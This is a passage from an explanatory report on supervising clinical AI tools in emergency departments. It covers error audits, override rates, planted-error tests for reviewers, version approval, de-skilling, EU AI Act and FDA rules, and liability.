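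Other evidence suggests that monitoring is often weak. About a quarter of US hospitals used AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two deployments in England's National Health Service. At launch, procurement and data protection were more complete than staff readiness, local testing, and rules for monitoring and stopping the tool.

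Hospitals have only limited research to guide supervision after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found 18 eligible studies of what happens to clinical AI after development, only some of which monitored a tool in live use. The evidence from live use came mostly from richer countries and tended to be about radiology.

### What to record and what to audit

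For each output, a department needs a record of the text, the model version, any changes the reviewer made, how long the reviewer had it open, and what later happened to the patient. The department can use the times to identify some doctors who sign without reading. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 300-word discharge letter takes 75 seconds, so a doctor who signs it after four seconds has not read it. A long time is weaker evidence that the doctor did read it, because they may have walked away. Outcomes such as a return visit within three days are useful but incomplete, since some patients go to another hospital.

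One health system has shown that detailed logging is practical. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes its platform, Scout, which lets staff build reusable requests for searching and summarising patient records. Scout logs each use along with the response, citations, cost and any feedback. The health system can therefore sample past answers, repeat a request after a model change, and find out who received an answer affected by a fault. Staff had used 752 of these requests 15,322 times, but only two had completed central review for use across the organisation, so the health system could not have relied on central review alone. The study followed the platform for only 29 days after all staff got access, which is too short to show whether anyone keeps reading the logs.

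The department also needs someone other than the original reviewer to check a random sample of accepted outputs. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) warns that occasional unplanned review is likely to miss important failures, and that reviewing every message causes fatigue and errors. The paper draws on a chatbot that coaches people between therapy sessions.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends having reviewers check risky cases, such as rare or severe illnesses, instead of a fixed share of all cases. This finds more errors per hour of review, but only the kinds someone expected, so a department should also audit some cases at random.

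The same paper proposes tracking how often the clinician and the model are wrong about the same case. If this rate rises, the clinician's judgment is giving less protection against the model's errors. To measure the rate, a department needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the model's output.

### Why override rates mislead

Many departments will find it easiest to monitor the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. In the notation used earlier, where *e* is the model's error rate, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate:

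override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Many combinations of *e*, *d* and *f* give the same result. Here are two invented departments, each with 10,000 outputs a month and an override rate of 2 percent:

| | Good model, attentive reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 210 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 190 | 190 |
| Right outputs changed | 10 | 10 |
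| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 19% |
| Errors among the 9,800 accepted outputs | 20 | 810 |

The two departments' dashboards would look identical. But an auditor who checked 200 accepted outputs in each would probably find no errors in the first department's sample and about 16 in the second's.

The audit also gives an estimate of the catch rate. If 16 of the 200 audited outputs are wrong, or 8 percent, then about 784 of the 9,800 accepted outputs are wrong. The reviewers corrected 190, so they caught 190 of about 974 errors, or 20 percent. With a sample this size, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 28 percent, and even 28 percent would be alarmingly low. Someone also has to audit a sample of the overrides, because the calculation depends on how many of them were right.

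A clean audit is harder to interpret, because finding no errors in a sample of 200 accepted outputs is compatible with 1.5 percent of all accepted outputs being wrong. That would mean 147 missed errors and a catch rate of only 56 percent. A clean audit of 1,000 would put the catch rate at 87 percent or more. A department with a very good model can build up a sample of this size over several months, as long as the model doesn't change during that time.

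Published studies rarely report even the override rate. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found only four that did, with rates from 12 to 38 percent. These rates leave out what *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the "silent override", in which clinicians learn to ignore unreliable advice. Doctors who stop opening a tool, as many did with SHAKED, have no advice to reject, so the override rate can be low because they have given up on the tool.

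A language model could do some of the auditing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which language models graded medical AI outputs. Where researchers compared the grades with experts' judgments, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks. It seems reasonable to have a model screen all accepted outputs and send the suspicious ones to a clinician, but people should grade the random sample. Otherwise the audit will miss any error that misleads both models.

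### Planting errors safely

An audit depends on real errors, which a good model rarely makes. A department can get results sooner with a planted-error test, which mixes correct drafts with ones that contain known mistakes, such as a drug dose ten times too high or a left-sided fracture described as right-sided.

The safest place for this test is a training copy of the record system with invented or past patients. But reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do at the end of a night shift. To reduce this effect, a department can spread the test cases over normal shifts, one or two at a time, in a queue of non-urgent drafts for invented patients. The software must keep planted drafts from leaving the system and show reviewers the error as soon as they sign. Planting a wrong triage level for a real patient would be indefensible, because a nurse might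 act on it before the software blocked it.

Results from planted-error tests are more useful for judging a department than a person. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60 percent, but their true rate could be from about 39 to 78 percent. If 30 reviewers each get ten planted errors and together find 180 of the 300, the range for the department narrows to roughly 54 to 65 percent. Disciplining staff over their individual scores would also give them a reason to reject anything doubtful.

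The planted errors must resemble the ones the tool makes. Otherwise staff learn to spot a wrong dose but remain just as likely to overlook a missing diagnosis. The best source of examples is the department's own audits, with new ones added whenever reviewers miss something.

### Limits that stop the tool

Monitoring protects patients only if bad results lead to action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, says researchers still need to work out which measurements should trigger a response. A department therefore has to choose its own limits, preferably before launch, when nobody depends on the tool yet. The following limits are illustrative.

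| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm linked to an output | One case | Pause that use the same day and investigate |
| Errors in a monthly audit of 200 accepted outputs | Six or more | Pause that type of output |
| Catch rate in planted-error tests | Below 60% | Reduce the workload or add a second check, then test again |
| New model version | Any | Repeat the local tests before staff see its outputs |

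The audit limit depends on how often the department is willing to pause the tool unnecessarily. If the department tolerates errors in 1 percent of accepted outputs, a limit of six errors would be reached by chance in about one monthly audit in 60. If the true rate rose to 5 percent, the next audit would have a more than 90 percent chance of triggering a pause. A limit of three errors would detect smaller increases, but it would also pause a tool with a 1 percent error rate in about one month out of three.

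Someone also needs the authority to act on these limits. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) argues that organisations do not always clearly assign responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI, citing the Epic model as one of several documented cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes giving named people the power to pause the tool and requiring them to order a new audit after any safety signal or significant version change.

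An emergency department has to have someone present at all hours, including nights and weekends, who can switch the AI tool off. The senior doctor or the nurse in charge should be able to do this for the whole department without calling the supplier, and a different person, such as the medical director, should decide when to turn it back on. Staff also need to know how to work without the tool. A department that has never practised triage without its software may hesitate to switch it off, even when the tool is clearly wrong.

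### Approving a new version

An updated model can be better on average but worse at something important. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, for deciding whether to release an update. The system compares each new version with fixed performance limits and with an earlier reference version, always using the same test cases. It also checks whether new patient data differ from the data the model was trained on. The possible decisions are approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection.

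A separate alarm covers the version already in use, because rejecting an update leaves the old model running, and that model may have become unsafe too.

Afdideh and colleagues tested AEGIS on a sepsis model by retraining it ten times and deliberately distorting some of the data. The original version detected 72.3 percent of sepsis cases in a test set of 4,067 patients. The table shows four of the later versions.

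| Data added or changed | Sensitivity of the new version | Decision on the new version | Alarm about the version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from another hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| Other-hospital data mixed into the training set | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 100 patients with extremely distorted values | 69.7% | Approval | Yes |
| 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Rejection | Yes |

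The version with 70.2 percent sensitivity was above the fixed minimum of 66 percent, but AEGIS sent it for clinical review because it was 2.1 points below the original, more than the 1.5 points allowed. AEGIS then approved the next version, even though its sensitivity was slightly lower still. A hospital using such a system should therefore examine the exact rules and test them on difficult examples before relying on its approvals.

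The rejected version also shows that a model can score well on a summary measure while missing many cases. It missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its ROC-AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.912, barely below the original's 0.922.

These tests show that AEGIS follows its rules when researchers create a problem for it to find. A test on real differences between two hospitals provides better evidence of how well it detects changes. With batches of at least 500 patients, AEGIS recognised every batch from the second hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. A department with 200 patients a day would collect 500 in two and a half days. Gradual changes within one hospital may be harder to detect than a switch to another hospital's patients.

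The system detects changes in the input data (covariate shift) but not changes in how those data relate to outcomes (concept drift), so it could miss a new disease that produces familiar symptoms. The sepsis model used numerical data such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the limits were only illustrative. An emergency department using a language model would need other ways to detect changes in free text. It could still borrow the main idea by running each new version of the model on several hundred of the department's past cases before release. Since the patients in a fixed test set never change, the department should also add recent cases.

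AEGIS is a decision aid and has no authority to approve devices, as the Greek news site Newsbeast notes. It also checks only the model. A department should repeat the planted-error test after a major update, because staff who have learned the old version's typical mistakes may miss new ones.

### Skills that go unused

De-skilling means losing an ability through lack of practice. It threatens supervision because a doctor who can no longer read a scan without AI can't reliably tell when the AI is wrong.

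The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

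| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

Adenomas are growths that can become cancerous, so missing them matters. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Critics objected that the comparison was observational and that other things had changed at the same time. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth and searched less actively without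 it. The immediate result for patients would be the same, but a habit of attention is probably easier to restore than a lost skill.

The study gives good reason to measure unaided performance, but it doesn't show how much skill emergency doctors lose by using language models. Finding growths on a moving image is a narrow visual task, while diagnosing chest pain also involves questioning and examining the patient. Trainees who have always had a suggested diagnosis on the screen may never fully learn to diagnose without one.

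Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. One option is regular practice without the tool, on simulated patients or during selected shifts, but if the tool helps, patients on those shifts lose its benefit. Triage nurses can instead record their own rating before seeing the software's, so that they practise on every patient and the department can still use the software's advice. If someone checks a sample of these ratings against the patients' final diagnoses, the department can also see whether the nurses' unaided accuracy is falling.

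A department could test doctors who work from AI drafts on a set of cases without AI help, before launch and once or twice a year afterwards. It should change some of the cases each time so that the doctors don't just remember the answers.

### Staff, training and incidents

This work takes time from people who have little to spare. If auditors spend five minutes on each output and check 200 accepted outputs and 50 overrides a month, they need about 21 hours. Giving each of 30 reviewers a 20-minute planted-error session adds ten hours, bringing the monthly total to 31, roughly a fifth of a full-time post. A department that leaves these hours out when it calculates the time its tool saves will overestimate the benefit.

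The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes proposals by the law professor Nicholson Price. He warns that clinicians are most rushed in poorly funded settings, and he wants hospitals to give them clear, limited roles, supported by onboarding, training and monitoring. For example, a department could make the doctor responsible for checking the drugs and follow-up instructions in a discharge letter, and have a pharmacist or a simple software rule recheck the doses.

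Training should use the tool's recent local errors and include new and temporary staff, who are often on duty at night. It should also cover cases where the tool was right and the reviewer overruled it. When the tool is updated, staff need to know what has changed, even if the screen looks the same.

Hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality meetings, where doctors discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes similar reviews for AI failures, led by a group independent of the tool's developers and vendors. Each review would classify the failure and produce a corrective action, with a named person responsible and a follow-up plan.

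Such a review should reconstruct the whole chain of supervision. If a patient went home with the wrong dose, the group would need to find out whether the record or the model introduced the error, whether the doctor opened the draft, how many other drafts were waiting, and why nobody phoned the patient. Writing only "doctor failed to check" would leave the next doctor working under the same conditions. The review should also cover near misses, because an error corrected a minute before discharge could easily have been corrected too late. Reporting has to take seconds, with the output and model version attached automatically, or busy staff won't do it.

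New tools deserve the closest attention. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 were subject to recalls, and that 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

However, incident reports can't replace audits. Afdideh and colleagues cite Babic and colleagues' analysis of 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's adverse-event database. That database records individual events, and a gradual decline in performance isn't an individual event. If a triage tool slowly goes from missing 5 percent of emergencies to missing 8 percent, each extra miss may look like an ordinary error to the staff involved. Only a comparison of audits over time would reveal the change.

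## What does the law ask of clinicians, hospitals and developers?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US device law requires a hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The AI Act lists what a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do and what the hospital must provide for them, but lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2027 and 2028. Under US law, a program may fall outside the FDA's control if a clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations.

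### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the product or identify steps for the hospital to take. Either way, the overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
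- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

This list covers much of the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but it doesn't mention time. A doctor with 20 seconds for each draft can formally have all of these abilities. The duty on automation bias is also modest because it concerns awareness, and even trained physicians did worse with wrong advice in the Lahore trial. A provider that only adds a warning to the screen might claim to have complied. Technical standards, and eventually courts, will have to settle whether that is enough.

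Article 26 binds the deployer, which in this setting is usually the hospital. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain what the article requires of healthcare facilities. The hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

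A hospital that puts a temporary nurse in charge of checking a triage tool on her first night, with no training and no permission to change its ratings, would fail on both training and authority. "Support" is vaguer, but it could reasonably include enough time to read the outputs. A hospital that expects one doctor to review 80 minutes' worth of drafts every hour is probably not supporting that doctor's oversight.

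Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, where the hospital controls them. These logs may not show what the doctor changed or how long a draft was open, which would limit their use for supervision. Patients often have years to bring a negligence claim, so a hospital that deletes everything after six months may lose the evidence it needs to defend itself.

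Breaking the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26 percent of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act.

### When medical software counts as high-risk

Medical software can be classified as high-risk in two ways. *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains the more common one. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most diagnostic and decision-support software needs this assessment. The exceptions are low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves.

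A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes systems that evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances or triage emergency patients. It names emergency triage but not diagnosis, so Taylor Wessing's reading fits diagnostic tools and clinical decision support better than that of Dennstädt and colleagues, who place both under Annex III. A program that suggests a triage level in an emergency department may well be high-risk on both grounds.

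Dennstädt and colleagues treat symptom checkers on hospital websites as limited-risk systems, which mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. That may be right for symptom checkers that give general health information. But if the developer intends a symptom checker to tell a particular person whether their chest pain needs an ambulance, it does much the same job as a triage tool and may qualify as a medical device.

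The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Software used solely for convenience or service efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that reorders a radiologist's queue should still qualify, even if its supplier calls it an efficiency feature, because a patient with a brain bleed could die if their scan were moved to the end of the queue.

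### The new dates, and the position in December 2026

Lawmakers adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Omnibus postpones the main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Earlier advice can therefore be out of date. For example, Dennstädt and colleagues' guide, published in June 2026, gives August 2026 as the deadline.

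| Duty | Original date | Current date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025 | Softer version since 27 July 2026 | Yes |
| Tell people they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Articles 14 and 26 for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Articles 14 and 26 for devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

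For a triage tool that is high-risk on both grounds, a hospital would be safest to prepare for the earlier date.

In December 2026, the AI Act requires a hospital to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but does not yet require it to appoint a competent overseer. The original Act required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Under the new wording, they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual, so a hospital could comply even if some of its reviewers don't understand how the tool fails. Medical device law and data protection law continue to apply.

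A supplier that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new high-risk requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Replacing the language model behind a diagnostic tool could well count as a significant change, though the Omnibus doesn't address that case. The Act also sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which may matter to public hospitals.

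The link with device law is still unsettled. Manufacturers wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, and the European Parliament proposed a version of this. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, complained that the final deal kept medical technology under both sets of rules while exempting some industrial AI. Manufacturers reasonably object to duplicated paperwork, since device law already requires them to manage risks and monitor their products. But an assessment of a device's general safety may barely cover how doctors respond to its mistakes.

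As a compromise, the Omnibus requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law and other product laws already give equal or better protection, so that the AI Act's duplicate requirements can be dropped. This could limit how Article 14 applies to medical devices. Hospitals will still have to provide competent overseers under Article 26, which the Commission's power does not cover. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. According to Taylor Wessing, the result will depend on the final text of that revision, which lawmakers had not agreed when they settled the Omnibus in May 2026.

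### The American test

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a correction on 29 January. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcription by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the full text. The guidance isn't legally binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency plans to regulate.

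| The software must | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | It uses a radiologist's written report | It analyses the scan itself |
| Use medical information | Symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines | Genetic data with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
| Support a health professional's decision without directing it | A ranked list of possible treatments | A specific treatment order, or advice to a patient |
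| Let the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation | The relevant guideline, with the patient facts that match it | A recommendation that doesn't show which facts influenced it |

The fourth criterion matters most for oversight. The developer must intend clinicians to be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which information the software uses, how they built and tested it, and what is known or missing for each patient. A doctor could read the general material before a shift, but has to check the patient's details during the visit.

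One of the FDA's examples shows that a product can fail this criterion even when the decision isn't urgent. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer tells doctors that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But the doctors can't see which facts it took from the patient's record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation. The FDA therefore classes it as a device.

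Software that uses a language model raises a similar difficulty. At an online meeting in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that such software may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. A program could show the guideline and blood results it used, and the doctor could check both. But the doctor couldn't see how the model weighed them, and the reasons displayed may not be the ones that produced the answer. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study also tended to accept wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them.

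The criterion concerns what the developer intends and what the design makes possible, and it sets no minimum rate for catching errors. The FDA may ask for usability testing if it doubts that a product allows independent review, but it has not recommended any particular kind of test. A program that meets all four criteria can therefore reach an emergency department without the FDA checking its accuracy or its effect on doctors, which leaves the hospital's own testing as the main safeguard.

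### Urgent decisions, single answers and images

Under the FDA's guidance, software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the recommendation independently. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. That seems likely, but the experiments with language models described earlier didn't compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones.

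In January 2026, the FDA moved its treatment of time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is the same and that developers still don't know exactly which decisions count as time-critical. The FDA's examples help only a little. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, but an official said at the March meeting that not every prediction about the next 24 hours would fail. Use in acute care doesn't automatically make a program a device, because the test is whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the particular recommendation.

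The FDA has relaxed its approach to software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. In one example, a program suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, and may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

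The National Law Review points out that this policy doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. In diagnosis, that is often what the doctor is trying to determine. If a model omits a torn aorta from the possible causes of chest pain, it may present a heart attack as the only reasonable explanation. The doctor then gets a shorter answer with fewer prompts to reconsider, and the error may make the software look eligible for lighter regulation.

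The rule is much stricter for images. Any program that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, even if it only produces a ranked list of possibilities for a doctor to consider. The rule also covers ordinary photographs used for a medical purpose, such as a patient's phone picture of a rash. Software that analyses the waveform of a heart tracing fails too. So a multimodal model that drafts a report from a radiograph is a device, while one that summarises the radiologist's written findings may not have to meet the FDA's device requirements.

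The same distinction applies to measurements. In the slides from the March meeting, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that routine vital signs from separate visits generally don't form a "pattern", but hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings do. A triage assistant can therefore use the blood pressure a nurse has just measured without that making it a device, but a program that analyses a continuous feed from a monitor is a device.

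The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so chatbots that advise patients fall outside it. The FDA still may not actively regulate all of them, because its other policies exempt some low-risk software from enforcement.

### A sepsis suggestion in the emergency department

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives with a fever, new confusion and low blood pressure, and a language model that has read her record suggests sepsis. In the US, the model's legal status depends on what its developer intends it to do and how the model presents the suggestion.

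| What the software does | Probable position under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|
| When the doctor asks, it lists several possible diagnoses with the evidence for each | Possibly exempt, if the intended use leaves time to review the evidence |
| It names only sepsis because the alternatives are highly improbable | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if there is time to review it |
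| It searches records for sepsis and alerts the doctor | Device, because the alarm supports a time-critical decision |
| It also analyses a chest radiograph or continuous monitor readings | Device, whatever form the answer takes |

Alerts are the clearest case of a device, because the FDA lists stroke and sepsis alarms as examples. A product like the Epic sepsis model would now appear to count as a device.

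The list of diagnoses is harder to classify. A developer could argue that the software is a general aid for thinking about a patient's illness and lists sepsis only when it is relevant. That argument would be reasonable in a same-day clinic, where the doctor usually has time to check the reasons, but this woman may need antibiotics and fluids within the hour. If the developer sells the software for recognising sepsis in emergency patients, it should expect the FDA to treat it as a device, even if the words "for consideration" appear on the screen. Developers who are unsure can ask the agency for a decision.

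A hospital can use software that is classified as a device, but the developer must usually obtain the FDA's authorisation first. Advice from exempt software can still be unsafe to follow, since the list and the alert could come from the same model and contain the same mistake.

The EU would treat the four versions more alike. Its device law covers software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and has no general exemption for recommendations that a doctor can review. All four would probably need an outside assessment and so count as high-risk under the AI Act.

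### State rules that turn on a clinician's review

California and Texas both have laws that directly address clinicians' review of AI output. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI produces for a hospital, clinic or doctor's office. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person. The provider can omit both if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

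An emergency department that sends AI-written discharge instructions could therefore leave out the notice once a doctor has reviewed them. This is sensible if the review is thorough, since patients would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every letter. But the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed the errors in most of the faulty drafts. Under the California rule, patients could receive such errors without being told that AI wrote the message.

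A second California law, Senate Bill 1120, allows health insurers to use AI when they review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may decide that care isn't medically necessary. The law doesn't specify how long the professional must spend on each refusal.

Texas regulates the treating clinician. Under Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, a health practitioner may use AI to help with a diagnosis or treatment plan if they act within the scope of their licence and review the records the AI creates. The review must meet standards set by the Texas Medical Board, and the practitioner must tell patients that they use AI. Since January 2026, House Bill 149 has also required providers to disclose AI used in a patient's care. In an emergency, they may do so as soon as reasonably possible, so a doctor can treat septic shock before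 explaining the software.

These laws give clinicians a clear reason to open the output, but a signature alone is poor evidence that they did. Edit records and audits of signed drafts would also help a department show that it complied.

### Guidance from professional bodies

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) recommends "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate AI during both development and use. This is broader than having a doctor check each answer, because it also gives people a say in how the system works before it reaches a patient. WHO guidance does not bind hospitals unless a government or regulator adopts it.

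Emergency medicine organisations in the US issued a joint consensus statement on AI in March 2026. The article for the American College of Emergency Physicians mentioned earlier gives more detailed advice, which is the writer's own. It recommends that no AI output decide a patient's disposition, meaning whether the patient goes home, to a ward or elsewhere. It advises physicians not to consult a public model about a real patient and not to accept a model's explanation as proof that it is right. It also advises departments never to deploy a tool that nobody will be responsible for after launch.

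These rules are stricter in places than the law. For example, the FDA's exemption depends partly on the software showing its reasons, while He warns doctors that reasons can mislead. His article isn't law, but professional guidance can affect a lawsuit because courts often hear evidence about what competent practitioners do, and a widely accepted recommendation can help establish that. One doctor's article would carry much less weight than a professional body's agreed standard.

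### Who may be liable for an error

Suppose an AI tool drafts discharge instructions with ten times the correct dose of a drug. The doctor signs them, and the patient takes that dose and is seriously harmed. The patient could have a claim against the doctor, the hospital, the developer, or more than one of them.

To win a negligence claim against a doctor, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner, and caused the harm by doing so. The doctor usually can't escape liability by saying that software wrote the dose. Signing an obviously dangerous dose without reading it would probably fall below the standard. A subtle error that most careful doctors would also have missed is harder to judge.

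A hospital is often liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be negligent itself if it chose an unsuitable tool, failed to train staff or ignored signs that reviewers were overloaded. Many US emergency physicians work for separate companies, which can make it harder for a patient to hold the hospital responsible for a doctor's mistake, but the hospital is still responsible for its own choices.

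How often careful doctors catch similar errors could matter in such a case, because the patient normally has to show that careful review would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If careful doctors catch seven in ten, that supports the claim against a doctor who signed without reading. If they catch only three in ten, the doctor can argue that reading the draft probably would not have helped. That low rate would count against the hospital, because it relied on a check that usually fails. Courts don't decide cases by averages alone, so the details of the error would matter too.

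Hospitals have mixed incentives to run planted-error tests. A good result helps show that supervision was reasonable, but a bad result can become evidence that managers knew about a danger, unless the law protects the records as confidential quality-improvement work. Avoiding the test is still a poor strategy, because a hospital that doesn't measure its reviewers' performance can't correct it, and a court may ask why it never checked.

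The claim against the developer depends more on the country. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The older rules still govern earlier products. Under the new directive, a patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

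In the US, product liability comes mainly from state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A developer may also argue that it warned the doctor about the tool's limits and that the doctor was responsible for acting on the warning or passing it on. So human review can help the developer's defence, even if the developer knew that reviewers often miss its model's mistakes. A warning that doctors can't realistically act on should be a weaker defence, but courts have decided few cases about current medical AI.

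### Following or overruling the AI

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines how a doctor's legal risk depends on the AI's advice and on standard care, the treatment that competent doctors would normally give. It concludes that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. The table outlines the doctor's legal risk when a patient is harmed.

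| The AI recommends | The doctor follows it | The doctor overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Lower risk, because both the AI and normal practice support the decision | Higher risk, because the doctor departed from both |
| Unusual care | Higher risk if the advice was wrong | Traditionally lower risk, because the doctor gave standard care |

The bottom right cell is the most likely to change. If an AI tool becomes accurate enough for most doctors to rely on, following its advice may become part of standard care. A doctor who overrules it would then need a better reason than habit. The change will probably be gradual, so for some years doctors may face expert criticism whether they follow the tool or overrule it.

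*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged such cases as jurors might. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which a physician received an AI recommendation about a drug dose and the patient was later harmed. If the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not give the physician similar protection.

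The participants considered both the AI's advice and normal practice, rather than simply punishing doctors for following a machine. When a patient came to harm, a doctor who had ignored unusual advice from the AI could still look unreasonable to them. This weakens the common claim that doctors can protect themselves legally by always returning to standard care.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested a case closer to emergency work. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI tool had flagged the abnormality than if the tool had also missed it. Telling the jurors how often the tool was wrong reduced the radiologist's disadvantage.

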